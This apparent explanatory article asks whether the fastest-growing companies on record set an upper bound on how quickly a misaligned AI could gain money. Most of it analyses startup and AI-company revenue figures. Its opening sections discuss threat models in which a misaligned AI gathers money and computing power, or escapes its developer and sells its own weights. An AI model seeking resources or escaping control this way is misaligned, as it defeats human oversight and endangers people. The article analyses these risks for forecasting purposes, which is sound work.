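# Record company growth as an upper bound on how fast an AI could gain resources

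## What is the argument from record company growth?

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Much of the writing on the danger from such systems supposes that one might try to gather money, computing power and influence, since these help with almost any goal. For example, Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, writes that more computing power would let the system run many copies of itself, run them faster, or train new AI systems. He writes that how much money it could get depends on its starting position, its capabilities, and the constraints and competition it faces.

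How fast an AI could get the money matters too, because people have more time to notice and respond if it accumulates slowly. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, relies heavily on speed in arguing that even AIs with only human-level ability could defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival it in population and resources.

The argument from record company growth is one way to estimate how soon a misaligned AI could gain large sums of money if it began with almost none and had to earn what it wanted. Many companies also began with almost no money, and a few of them grew extremely fast. Record companies are those with the fastest revenue growth known for their time and size. The argument treats their pace as an upper bound, meaning a pace that an AI would be very unlikely to exceed.

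### The premises

The argument has no standard published statement, so the version here is a reconstruction. It runs:

1. The record companies are the best of a very large number of attempts.
2. They had staff, a brand, investors and a legal identity (a registered existence, with named responsible people, that lets an actor sign contracts and hold accounts). An AI acting alone would lack these.
3. So an AI acting alone would be unlikely to grow faster than the record companies did.

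Figures from the startup investor Y Combinator give a sense of how many companies are started for each one that sets a record. Its co-founder Graham (2026) says in *How to Earn a Billion Dollars* that it has funded about 6,500 companies since 2005 and that about 30 of their founders have become billionaires so far. Fewer than one in 200 of these companies has therefore produced a billionaire founder, even if each of those founders came from a different company.

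The more companies a growth record covers, the less likely a newcomer is to beat it. Suppose the growth rates of n companies and one newcomer are all random draws from the same distribution. Each of the n + 1 is equally likely to have the highest rate, so the newcomer beats the old record with probability 1/(n + 1), or about 0.015% for Y Combinator's 6,500 companies. If an AI instead ran k separate ventures, the probability that at least one would beat the record is k/(n + k), or about 13% for a thousand ventures.

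The argument also assumes that the AI is an ordinary entrant in the lottery, which it plainly isn't. It therefore depends on the claim that lacking staff, a brand, investors and a legal identity would slow the AI down. Byrne Hobart's newsletter essay *The Wealth-Creation Speed Limit*, in The Diff, gives some idea of how large this handicap could be. Hobart asked what one person working alone could build into a huge company. He ruled out retail and anything else that needs customer support, most manufacturing, anything that needs more than one specialist, and anything regulated. He reckoned that even in a deregulated field, a billion-dollar business creates enough work for at least one full-time lawyer. That left two candidates, an artist and a hedge fund that outsources its back office. Hobart had humans in mind, and some of his exclusions apply poorly to an AI, which could presumably answer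 its own support requests. The main dispute is whether an AI's advantages in speed and copying would outweigh what it lacks.

The words "acting alone" also narrow the conclusion considerably, because an AI with human accomplices, or one working inside an established company, could borrow most of what it would otherwise lack.

"Almost no money" is an assumption as well. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) imagine an AI that escapes from the company that spent a trillion dollars building it, and that starts with between a hundred and a million times fewer resources than the company. They compare it to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. They calculate that the employee would need 13 years to catch up at a "2x higher yearly growth rate", which is right if the gap halves every year. A commenter under the post pointed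 out that if the fund earns 5% a year and the employee 10%, catching up takes more like 189 years.

This supports the argument from company records, but Xu and Shulman add that an employee who knows the fund's trading strategies may take closer to 10% of its value than 0.01%. The escaped AI likewise has its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and they estimate that a competitor might pay between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion for them. An AI that could find such a buyer would not need to grow like a startup, so the argument from company records applies only if it can't find one.

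Two related arguments concern much larger gains. In *AI Risk Again*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that individual ventures have always been small compared with the world economy, and that it would be far outside all prior experience for one to explode from tiny to more powerful than everyone else combined. In an earlier post on the blog, he argued that a project that isolates itself to protect its innovations also cuts itself off from the revenue it needs to grow. At the end of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought judges it plausible but unlikely that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. In its example, a company with a monopoly on frontier AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns, so its capital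 has to double every month. Neither argument helps much in estimating how long an AI would need to make its first hundred million dollars, a far smaller gain.

### Forecasting from a reference class

Using past companies to predict how a new actor will do is a form of reference-class forecasting. A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how a new one will go. The method goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who wrote the report *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. According to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), they thought forecasters go wrong mainly by neglecting how similar ventures turned out. People take an "inside view", in which they study the plan in front of them and imagine how it will unfold. Taking the "outside view" means setting aside those details and looking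 at the outcomes of similar ventures. Flyvbjerg gives three steps: choosing a class of similar past projects, establishing the distribution of their outcomes, and placing the new project in that distribution.

His illustration comes from Kahneman's own experience on a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. About 40% had given up, he recalled, and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The team carried on regardless and took another eight. (Kahneman, telling the story in McKinsey Quarterly, grants that the expert's informal survey was hardly scientific.)

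The most similar published argument to the one from record growth applies this outside view to an AI developer. In 2025, OpenAI projected that its yearly revenue would grow from around $10 billion to $100 billion within three years. In *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, looked for companies that had done this and found none. It concluded that OpenAI would probably miss its target. Epoch AI was forecasting a company that already had staff, customers and investors, so its analysis doesn't include the claim that an AI acting alone would be handicapped.

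In the textbook method, Flyvbjerg's forecaster adjusts a first guess towards the average of the class, whereas the argument from record growth uses only the extreme cases. This is practical because successful companies advertise their growth, while failed ones leave little data behind. But the estimate then rests on a handful of cases and changes each time a company breaks a record. Flyvbjerg also warns that the outside view may fail to predict outcomes without precedent.

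An upper bound based on the company growth records of 2024 would already be too low. Hobart found that companies were reaching $50 billion in inflation-adjusted revenue faster and faster. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a forecaster recalls assuming that growth at AI companies would slow as it had at earlier software companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then tripled its revenue in one quarter. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $30 billion the following April.

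A forecaster also has to choose a reference class. Flyvbjerg wants one broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be truly comparable, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls the choice a matter of "both art and science". There is no class of misaligned AIs that built businesses, so the forecaster has to use another, such as software startups, all companies, one-person firms, or perhaps criminal enterprises. Each would give a different ceiling on how fast an AI could gain resources.

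### What the revenue figures measure

Reports of fast growth use several measures that are easy to confuse, and the gaps between them widen as growth speeds up. For example, a hypothetical company's monthly sales grow by a steady 21% a month, from $1 million to $10 million in a year. Its revenue doubles about every 3.6 months, which is called its doubling time. In the final month, $8 million of the $10 million comes from subscriptions and the rest from one-off work. Serving customers costs 60 cents of every dollar they pay. All other costs, including wages and marketing, come to $45 million over the year. The founders started with nothing and raised $60 million from investors.

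| Measure | Definition | The invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | What a company earns from customers in a period, before any costs | $51.5 million for the year |
| Run rate | The revenue of a recent short period, usually a month, scaled up to a year | $120 million |
| Annual recurring revenue (ARR) | The yearly value of current subscriptions or contracts | $96 million |
| Gross margin | The share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, such as computing | 40% |
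| Operating profit or loss | Revenue minus all the costs of running the business, before financing items | A loss of about $24 million |
| Accumulated resources | Money and assets that an actor holds and can direct | About $36 million |

The run rate is more than double the year's actual revenue because it multiplies the best month by twelve. The two would be equal if sales were flat. ARR is less reliable because companies define it differently. If this company counted its one-off work as recurring, it could announce an ARR of $120 million from the same sales. The company spent all of the $51.5 million its customers paid it and $24 million of the $60 million it raised from investors, so the $36 million it still holds is investors' money.

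### What the records might bound

A claim that an AI could not "grow faster" than the fastest-growing companies on record might refer to the time it takes to reach a given revenue, the growth rate at a given size, or the money the AI ends up keeping. A record for one of these is weak evidence about the others, because a company can rank high on one and low on another.

Companies and journalists often quote the time a company took to reach a given revenue. That figure depends on whether the clock starts at the company's founding, the product's launch or the first sale. It also combines slow early years with fast later ones. In *How long & how quickly can a business compound?*, the investor Tunguz compares the software companies Slack and Atlassian. Slack took seven years from its founding to reach $1 billion in revenue and Atlassian took 17, although they grew at similar rates in their later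 years.

Measuring a company's growth rate at a given size leaves out its slow start, but the rate holds only near that size. If the invented company kept multiplying its sales by ten every year, its run rate would pass $1 trillion after four more years. Similarly, Graham calculates that growing 15% a month for five years multiplies revenue by about 4,384. He adds that growth rates tend to slow over time and that the size of the market limits how long growth can last. A useful ceiling therefore needs a separate record growth rate for each range of revenue.

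Combining those records gives a faster path than any real company followed. Suppose one company grew from $1 million to $10 million in six months and then took 24 months to reach $100 million, while another took 18 months for the first stage and nine for the second. The faster company took 27 months in total, but the shortest times for each stage add up to 15. An analyst who wants a cautious ceiling should probably use 15 months, because an AI might do well at both stages, though nobody has shown that one actor can.

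The danger Carlsmith describes depends on how much money an AI keeps and can direct. Revenue loosely caps the part that comes from customers, since an actor can't keep more than they paid it and, after costs, will usually keep much less. But revenue doesn't cap money from other sources, such as investment, loans or theft. The commenter who corrected Xu and Shulman's hedge-fund calculation drew a similar distinction between capital that grows through its own returns and capital that other people hand over. The commenter argued that the second kind can grow much faster than doubling every year, and pointed to the assets that the investment firm BlackRock manages for its clients.

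## How quickly have software companies reached $100 million in annual revenue?

Software companies often announce when they reach $100 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR), so outsiders can compare how long each one took. As of 2016, the fastest known company had taken about three years to grow from $1 million to $100 million. By the end of 2025, two AI companies had claimed to reach $100 million in eight months.

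The older times to $100 million, for Slack (workplace messaging), Deel (international payroll) and Wiz (cloud security), come from Shearwater's *$0 to $100m ARR in 3 years?*, an article that warns founders about over-optimistic sales forecasts. Asplund's *Cursor at $100M ARR* estimates the time for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Asplund writes for Sacra, a research firm that estimates the revenue of private companies.

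The companies themselves reported the most recent times. Tech.eu's *Lovable becomes fastest software company ever to reach $100M ARR* (2025) covers the claim by Lovable, which turns plain-language descriptions into working apps. Manus, which sells an AI agent that carries out users' tasks, made a similar announcement in December 2025. Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer, had done the same by June 2026. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, counted the eight months from the launch of Arena's paid service.

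| Reached $100 million | Company | Reported time | Clock starts at | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Slack | About 36 months | $1 million in ARR | 5.4 months | Shearwater |
| Early 2022 | Deel | 20 months | $1 million in ARR | 3.0 months | Shearwater |
| Mid-2022 | Wiz | 18 months | $1 million in ARR | 2.7 months | Shearwater |
| End of 2024 | Cursor | About 12 months | $1 million in ARR | 1.8 months | Asplund (estimate) |
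| July 2025 | Lovable | 8 months | Launch, or $1 million in ARR | 1.2 months or less | Tech.eu |
| December 2025 | Manus | 8 months | Launch | 1.2 months or less | Manus |
| By June 2026 | Arena | 8 months | Launch of its paid service | 1.2 months or less | Angelopoulos |

Growing from $1 million to $100 million in annual revenue takes about 6.64 doublings (2^6.64 ≈ 100). Slack did this in 36 months, or 5.4 months per doubling, and Cursor in 12 months, or 1.8 months per doubling. This calculation doesn't work when the starting revenue is zero. But a company that reached $100 million eight months after its first sale took at most eight months to get there from $1 million, so its doubling time was at most 1.2 months.

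A company can reach $100 million in ARR after collecting far less than $100 million from customers. If ARR grows at a constant percentage rate from $1 million to $100 million over T years, total sales during that time are 99T/ln(100) million dollars, or about $21.5 million per year of growth. On this assumption, Slack's customers paid it about $65 million over its three years, and Cursor's paid about $21.5 million over its one. A company that took eight months would have collected about $14 million. The faster a company grows, the less it has collected by the time it reaches $100 million in ARR, and its costs still have to be subtracted from that amount.

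### Where the clock starts

Cursor took 12 months to grow from $1 million to $100 million in ARR. It had launched publicly in April 2023, about 20 months before it reached $100 million, and Sacra's *Cursor* dates the company to 2022. *What “Working” Means in the Era of AI Apps* (Moore and Andrusko, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says that Cursor reported $100 million in revenue in its first year. *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty ‘ARR’* (Garfinkle, 2025), in Fortune, says that it went from nothing to $100 million in a year. Both seem to treat the time from $1 million as the time from zero.

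Lovable's eight months are ambiguous in a similar way. Silicon Canals described the record as growth from $1 million to $100 million, and Plushcap's summary of Lovable's own post also counts from the first $1 million. But Lovable launched its product in November 2024, only eight months before the announcement. Eight months can be right from both launch and the first $1 million only if Lovable reached $1 million within a few weeks of launching, which is plausible given how fast it grew at first.

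The ranking changes with the starting point:

| Company | From $1 million in ARR | From launch | From founding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz | 18 months | Unknown | About 30 months |
| Cursor | About 12 months | About 20 months | Two to three years |
| Lovable | 8 months or less | 8 months | One and a half to two and a half years |
| Arena | 8 months or less | 8 months from its first paid service | About 13 months from incorporation |

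Cursor grew from $1 million to $100 million in annual revenue six months faster than Wiz, but it may have been no faster when measured from founding. Sacra's *Wiz hit $100M ARR in 18 months* dates Wiz's founding to January 2020, about 30 months before it reached $100 million. Arena was the fastest when measured from its incorporation in April 2025. But The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) traces it back to a 2023 research project at the University of California, Berkeley, so it had spent roughly two years attracting users before it sold anything.

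Tech.eu's claim that Lovable was faster than OpenAI depends on when you start counting for OpenAI. According to Shearwater, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told staff in October 2023 that the company was generating $1.3 billion a year. That was less than a year after it released ChatGPT, but about eight years after its founding. If its annual revenue had grown at a constant percentage rate from $1 million at ChatGPT's release to $1.3 billion 11 months later, it would have passed $100 million in about seven months, sooner than Lovable. OpenAI was already selling access to its models before ChatGPT, so it probably started from a higher figure.

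The reported times also vary between accounts. In March 2025, *AI revenue comes in hot. But can it stick?* (Garfinkle, 2025) reported that the voice company ElevenLabs had gone from zero to nearly $100 million in about 24 months. Six months later, Garfinkle gave the time as 20 months.

An AI that began with almost nothing would have to build a product and find its first customers before it reached $1 million. Shearwater estimates that this typically takes two years. But an AI might write the software much faster than human founders do, so an upper bound based on time since founding could underestimate how fast it could grow. Measuring from the first sale is probably more cautious, because it excludes the time spent building the product but includes the search for customers, which an AI without a reputation may find hard to speed up.

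By that measure, Manus is the fastest company in the table. It launched its agent in March 2025, and Amazon's *Manus selects AWS to power general purpose AI agent serving millions globally* (2025) reports a run rate of $90 million four months after Manus began selling subscriptions. Amazon supplies Manus with cloud computing, so the figure presumably came from Manus. Growing from $1 million to $90 million takes about 6.5 doublings, so Manus must have doubled its sales at least every 19 days on average. The company dates its $100 million milestone to eight months after launch because it counts only ARR toward that milestone, excluding usage-based and other revenue.

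### Growth slowed on the way up

Several of these companies also reported revenue from before they reached $100 million, and growth was already slowing at most of them. Lovable had $17 million in ARR after three months, according to Garfinkle, and $50 million in revenue after six, according to Moore and Andrusko. Even if it had $1 million at launch, its revenue doubled about every three weeks for the first three months. It then doubled about every two months until it reached $100 million. Sacra's *Lovable at $84M ARR growing 36% MoM* is consistent with this, since growth of 36% a month doubles revenue in two and a quarter months.

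The next two doublings took about four months each. Lovable reached $200 million in November 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Lovable's CEO targets enterprise customers*) and had passed $400 million by March 2026 (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth*). If Lovable's ARR had kept multiplying by 17 every three months, as it did at first, its ARR one year after launch would have been about $84 billion instead of $200 million.

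Arena followed much the same pattern. In January 2026 the company, then called LMArena, announced that its run rate had passed $30 million less than four months after it launched its first commercial product. Counting from $1 million, its run rate doubled on average about every 25 days or faster. It took another four or five months to reach $100 million, doubling roughly every two and a half months.

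Manus's growth may have slowed the most. *AI Agent Startup Manus Reports Nearly $100 Million Run Rate* (zhangxinyue, 2025) quoted co-founder Ji Yichao in August 2025 as saying that the company's $90 million run rate was "about to hit $100 million". Four months later, Manus reported a total run rate of just over $125 million and said revenue had been growing by more than 20% a month since it released version 1.5 of its agent. At that pace, getting from $90 million to $125 million takes less than two months, so sales had probably stalled for a while before that release.

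Cursor seems to be the exception. Sacra estimates that Cursor's revenue doubled about every two months from $1 million to $500 million, only slightly slower than its pace up to $100 million.

Very small companies can grow even faster. Garfinkle recounts that Cluely, which sells an AI tool for people to "cheat on everything", claimed in 2025 to have doubled its ARR to $7 million in a week. At that size, a few million dollars of new contracts can double a company's revenue, but the next doubling takes twice as much.

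### What companies count as recurring revenue

Private companies don't have to publish audited accounts, and they have a lot of freedom in how they calculate annual recurring revenue (ARR). Garfinkle compares this with the older subscription software business, in which customers typically paid annually for each user. Companies in that business distinguished between the value of signed contracts, the ARR from contracts that had started, and the revenue they had booked. Typically, 80% to 90% of the signed value became ARR.

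Six venture capital investors told Garfinkle that founders' ARR figures now included trial projects, one-off deals and contracts that had not started. One of them had looked at a defence startup that claimed $325,000 in ARR. When asked about its big contract, the founder said that it was a two-week pilot and that he had it "on good authority" that the customer would keep paying. Another investor described startups that counted million-dollar yearly contracts even though the customer could cancel after three months.

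*How AI Startups Hallucinate Their Revenue Metrics*, by lesbarclays, reports that in April 2026 Scott Stevenson, founder of the startup Spellbook, called contracted ARR "a huge scam in AI startups". He objected to companies that sign contracts with most of the payments due later and then report those payments as current recurring revenue.

None of these examples involves a company in the table of records, but some of the record companies also use "ARR" loosely. Nolan reports that Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, said the company gets its figure by multiplying the previous month's revenue by twelve, which is a run rate by the usual definitions. Arena has described its $100 million as ARR, but The Next Web notes that its customers pay for what they use, so the revenue isn't recurring in the traditional sense. Manus is more careful and reports ARR separately from its total run rate.

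Even genuine subscriptions differ in how firmly they commit the customer. By Asplund's estimates, Wiz reached $100 million with about 260 business customers, whose contracts averaged $384,000 a year. Cursor reached it with about 360,000 customers, mostly individual developers paying $20 to $40 a month, who could presumably leave much more easily.

For the argument about AI, whether customers have paid matters more than whether the revenue recurs. An AI trying to get money quickly would gain as much from a one-off sale as from a first subscription payment of the same size. Lily Lyman, a partner at the investment firm Underscore VC, told Garfinkle that fast usage-based revenue is real even if it may not last. A run rate based on last month's payments is therefore good enough for comparing speeds, provided the month wasn't unusual. ARR from contracts that customers haven't started paying for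 is much less useful.

Overstated revenue also has a fairly small effect on the date of a milestone when a company is growing this fast. If only half of Cursor's reported ARR had been genuine, the genuine half would have reached $100 million one doubling later, which at Cursor's pace is 1.8 months. The record would then have been about 14 months instead of 12. The doubling time would be the same if the false share stayed constant, but if the false share grew, the true doubling time would be longer than the reported one.

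Lovable's run-rate record looks fairly secure, because its reported revenue doubled twice more in the next eight months, which a temporary spike in sales could hardly explain. However, all of Lovable's figures come from the company itself. The figure for Cursor is an estimate by Sacra, but Cursor's continued growth to $500 million and beyond makes an error of more than a few months unlikely. Arena's record holds for run rate but not for ARR. The figure for Manus is the fastest, but it is also the most doubtful guide to sustained growth, because the company's growth appears to have stalled. It would still belong in a cautious upper bound, since an AI might need to keep up that pace for only a few months.

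### How unusual the record companies are

Most successful software companies take far longer. Atlassian, which makes project management software, took ten years to reach $100 million, which is good by the benchmarks Shearwater cites from the venture capital firm Bessemer. The best companies in those benchmarks reach $10 million in two years and $100 million in five, doubling their revenue about every 11 months between those two points. Lovable doubled its revenue about every two months as it grew from $17 million to $100 million.

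Some AI companies have reached $100 million in annual revenue faster than earlier software companies. *7 Years to 100M ARR Used to Be Gold Now Its Bronze* (Walker, 2025) summarises later Bessemer data in which a group of fast-growing AI companies did so in two to three years, many of them while selling at a loss. Rike and Buchanan ask whether less than 24 months has become the new threshold for AI software companies, but they draw on standouts such as Cursor and Lovable, so 24 months shouldn't be taken as typical.

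Moore and Andrusko come closer to describing a typical AI startup. Before the AI boom, they write, $1 million in ARR after a year was a common benchmark for the best startups selling to businesses. Among the AI companies in their sample, the median business-facing startup had more than $2 million in ARR after its first year, and the median consumer startup had $4.2 million. A year after launch, Lovable had about $200 million, nearly 50 times the consumer median. The true median for AI startups is probably lower than the sample suggests, because the sample consists of companies that Andreessen Horowitz had "spent significant time with", and an investor is unlikely to spend much time with companies that look hopeless.

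Companies that announce reaching $100 million today can be much slower than the record holders and still present their growth as exceptional. In June 2026 Plaud (2026), which makes AI voice recorders, said that it had grown from $1 million to $100 million within two years, and called itself one of the fastest AI companies to do so. That would have been a record in 2016, but by 2022 Deel had already grown that much in 20 months. Capacity (2026), which automates customer support, spent several years building its product and then took three and a half years to grow from $5 million to $100 million, doubling its ARR about every ten months.

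Many companies grow quickly at first but never reach $100 million in annual revenue. Rebecca Lynn, an investor at Canvas Ventures, told Garfinkle that she had seen a lot of companies grow very quickly to around $30 million and then stop growing. Arena's closest rival, Yupp, also asked the public to compare AI models. It had raised $33 million but shut down in March 2026, The Next Web reports, about three months before Arena announced its $100 million.

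Shearwater counts more than 30,000 subscription software companies worldwide, which supports the premise that the record companies are the best of a very large number of attempts. A newcomer drawn from the same distribution would have about a 0.003% chance of beating them all.

However, the number of new records suggests that the distribution of growth rates is itself shifting. Suppose the number of software companies tripled between Slack's record and Lovable's. If the distribution had stayed fixed, chance alone would produce about one new record on average, and four or more only about 3% of the time. Deel, Wiz, Cursor and Lovable set four. Some older companies may have grown just as fast without announcing it, but there would have to be several of them to explain the pattern.

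An upper bound for an AI in the next few years should therefore assume a shorter time than the current record. Cursor and Lovable each cut the previous best time by about a third. Another cut of that size would shorten the record from eight months to a little over five, which is close to the time Manus took in 2025, measured by run rate.

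## How fast can revenue grow once a company is large?

Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $65 billion in seven months. Until 2026, the evidence suggested that companies grow much more slowly once they have billions in revenue. Most of the companies that reached $100 million fastest were already slowing down before they got there, and the fastest known company took five years to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion.

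### The records before 2026

In October 2025, Epoch AI looked for precedents for OpenAI's projected growth among US companies of the past fifty years, excluding growth that came mainly from mergers. Four had gone from less than $1 billion in yearly revenue to more than $10 billion within three years, which means their revenue doubled at least every 11 months on average. They were Uber (2014–2017); Cheniere Energy (2015–2018), which benefited from a boom in American natural gas; the vaccine maker Moderna, whose revenue spiked in 2021 because of the pandemic; and Google (2002–2005), the only one that went on to reach $100 billion.

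The next tenfold increase took much longer. Epoch AI found seven US companies whose revenue grew from about $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. Tesla and Meta took seven years, Nvidia, Apple and Amazon eight, Walmart nine and Google ten. Growing tenfold in seven years means doubling about every 25 months. Outside the US, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, took only five years, doubling about every 18 months.

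Growth in some years was much faster than these averages. Nvidia made almost all of its gains in two years near the end of the period, when its revenue more than doubled each year, starting from about $28 billion. Epoch AI found only two other cases of a company with over $10 billion in revenue more than doubling it in a year. Cheniere went from $16 billion to $33 billion in 2022, when gas prices spiked. Gilead Sciences went from $11 billion to $25 billion in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, a doubling time of about ten months. Revenue at both companies then levelled off and fell.

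Epoch AI didn't have a comprehensive database of company revenues. It found examples largely by asking three AI models and spot-checked the answers by hand, so it could easily have missed some, and any it missed could only make the true record faster. It also seems to have adjusted for inflation, since Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) puts Google's 2005 revenue at $6 billion, which is roughly $10 billion in 2024 prices.

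### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Auditors have to check the yearly accounts in a US prospectus, so these figures are much more reliable than the milestones that private startups announce. Financial Express (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic added its third-quarter results a week later, with revenue of about $17 billion.

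Anthropic's revenue grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025, so its growth sped up as it got larger. Even if revenue in the last quarter of 2026 only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion, or 11 times 2025's.

The quarterly figures are more revealing. Most of them can be calculated by subtraction from the half-year and nine-month totals in ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports revenue growth of 1,368% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, which can be used to calculate the split between the first two quarters of 2025.

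| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% | 2.8 months |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | 3.7 months |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | 5.3 months |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | 2.5 months |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | 2.3 months |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | 5.4 months |

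Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Growing 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.6 in a year. Growth had also slowed to almost exactly that rate in late 2025, but it reached 144% two quarters later, so the earlier slowdown was not a sign that the company was maturing.

But in the latest slowdown, unlike the earlier one, Anthropic's revenue rose by fewer dollars than in the quarter before. It rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second. In every previous quarter since the start of 2025, the dollar increase had been larger than the one before.

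Price cuts explain only a little of this. Nolan reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Adding that back would raise growth from 47% to 52%, and even 52% is probably too high, because some customers presumably used more when prices fell. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*, Anthropic also told investors that 5% to 7% of its revenue had come from distillation, in which developers train their own models on a stronger model's outputs, and that it had cut this back materially in the third quarter. If those sales had vanished entirely, adding them back as well would bring growth to a little under 60%, still far below 144%.

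Quarterly totals also lag behind the business, because each one combines three months of revenue. Run rates are rougher but more current. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in early 2026, reaching $30 billion in April. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) notes that it reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. The research firm SemiAnalysis then estimated it at about $74 billion from the third-quarter results, according to Business Standard.

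On these figures, Anthropic's revenue was doubling about every 1.8 months in early 2026, every three and a half months from April to July, and every ten or eleven months after that. The last figure is uncertain because it compares a leak with an outside estimate, but the third-quarter total supports it. A $65 billion run rate means revenue of about $5.4 billion in July, which leaves an average of about $5.8 billion a month for August and September, or $69 billion a year.

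According to Business Standard, a person at Anthropic's investor presentation said the company expected a run rate of $110 billion by the end of 2026. To get there from $74 billion in three months, Anthropic would have to grow almost 50%, which would mean returning to its average pace for the third quarter.

In early 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew as fast in percentage terms as Cursor's did on the way to its first $100 million. So although most companies slow down as they grow, size evidently doesn't put a firm limit on percentage growth, at least up to $30 billion in revenue.

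### OpenAI's growth

OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022, most of it from before ChatGPT, according to You and Bye. Epoch AI says that the company first passed $1 billion in 2023 and expected $13 billion in 2025. OpenAI was aiming for $35 billion in 2026, 2.7 times the figure it expected for 2025, according to *Presse* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX.

OpenAI had not published a prospectus by December 2026, so its recent figures come from leaks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50% from the second quarter and nearly tripled from a year earlier. OpenAI was therefore growing as fast as Anthropic that quarter, from a smaller base.

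Reports of OpenAI's run rate that autumn conflict. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. In October, a source told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a figure of $50 billion and projected $70 billion by the end of the year (The Paypers, 2026). The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) put annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier.

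The lower figure is much more likely to be right. A run rate of $70 billion in September would mean $5.8 billion in revenue that month, leaving only $4.2 billion of the quarter's $10 billion for July and August together. But You and Bye's run rate of over $40 billion for August implies more than $3.3 billion a month. Axios' sources may have reported the year-end projection as the current figure, or counted contracts that customers had not started paying for.

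If the $50 billion figure is right, OpenAI's revenue stopped growing for two months just after a quarter of nearly 50% growth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's results for the quarter were running nearly 20% below its own projections. Two months is a short time, and OpenAI was cutting prices, so this may be only a pause. But CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expected its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, and growth would have to resume soon for that to happen.

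### Why the two companies' figures are not like for like

Many customers buy AI models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the AI developer. According to You and Bye, Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives.

The accounting difference is large because much of Anthropic's revenue now comes through cloud companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that their share was 48% in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. It also reports that the fees Anthropic paid to these and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Those fees had been small before, so $2.7 billion is close to the total, or roughly a third of the $7.8 billion that customers spent through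 the cloud companies. When a customer spends $100 this way, Anthropic therefore reports $100 of revenue and about $35 of costs, while OpenAI, on the same terms, would report about $65 of revenue.

Subtracting the $2.7 billion lowers Anthropic's half-year revenue by about a sixth, from $16.3 billion to $13.6 billion. If the fees took the same share in the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue under OpenAI's method was about $14 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion. The adjustment matters more for when Anthropic overtook OpenAI. Axios reported in April that Anthropic had just done so, with a run rate of $30 billion against about $25 billion, but subtracting a sixth from Anthropic's figure makes the two roughly equal.

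The accounting affects growth less. Without the fees, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have been 12 or 13 times that of a year earlier, instead of 14.

Some of Anthropic's growth may also have come from customers it took from OpenAI. Adding the two companies' revenue together, as You and Bye do, removes this effect. Their combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, from $30 billion to $105 billion. In the autumn it was about $124 billion, if SemiAnalysis's estimate for Anthropic and the lower figure for OpenAI are right. Anthropic's own growth is still the better guide to an upper bound for a single AI, because a newcomer can also take customers from rivals.

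### How two sceptical forecasts turned out

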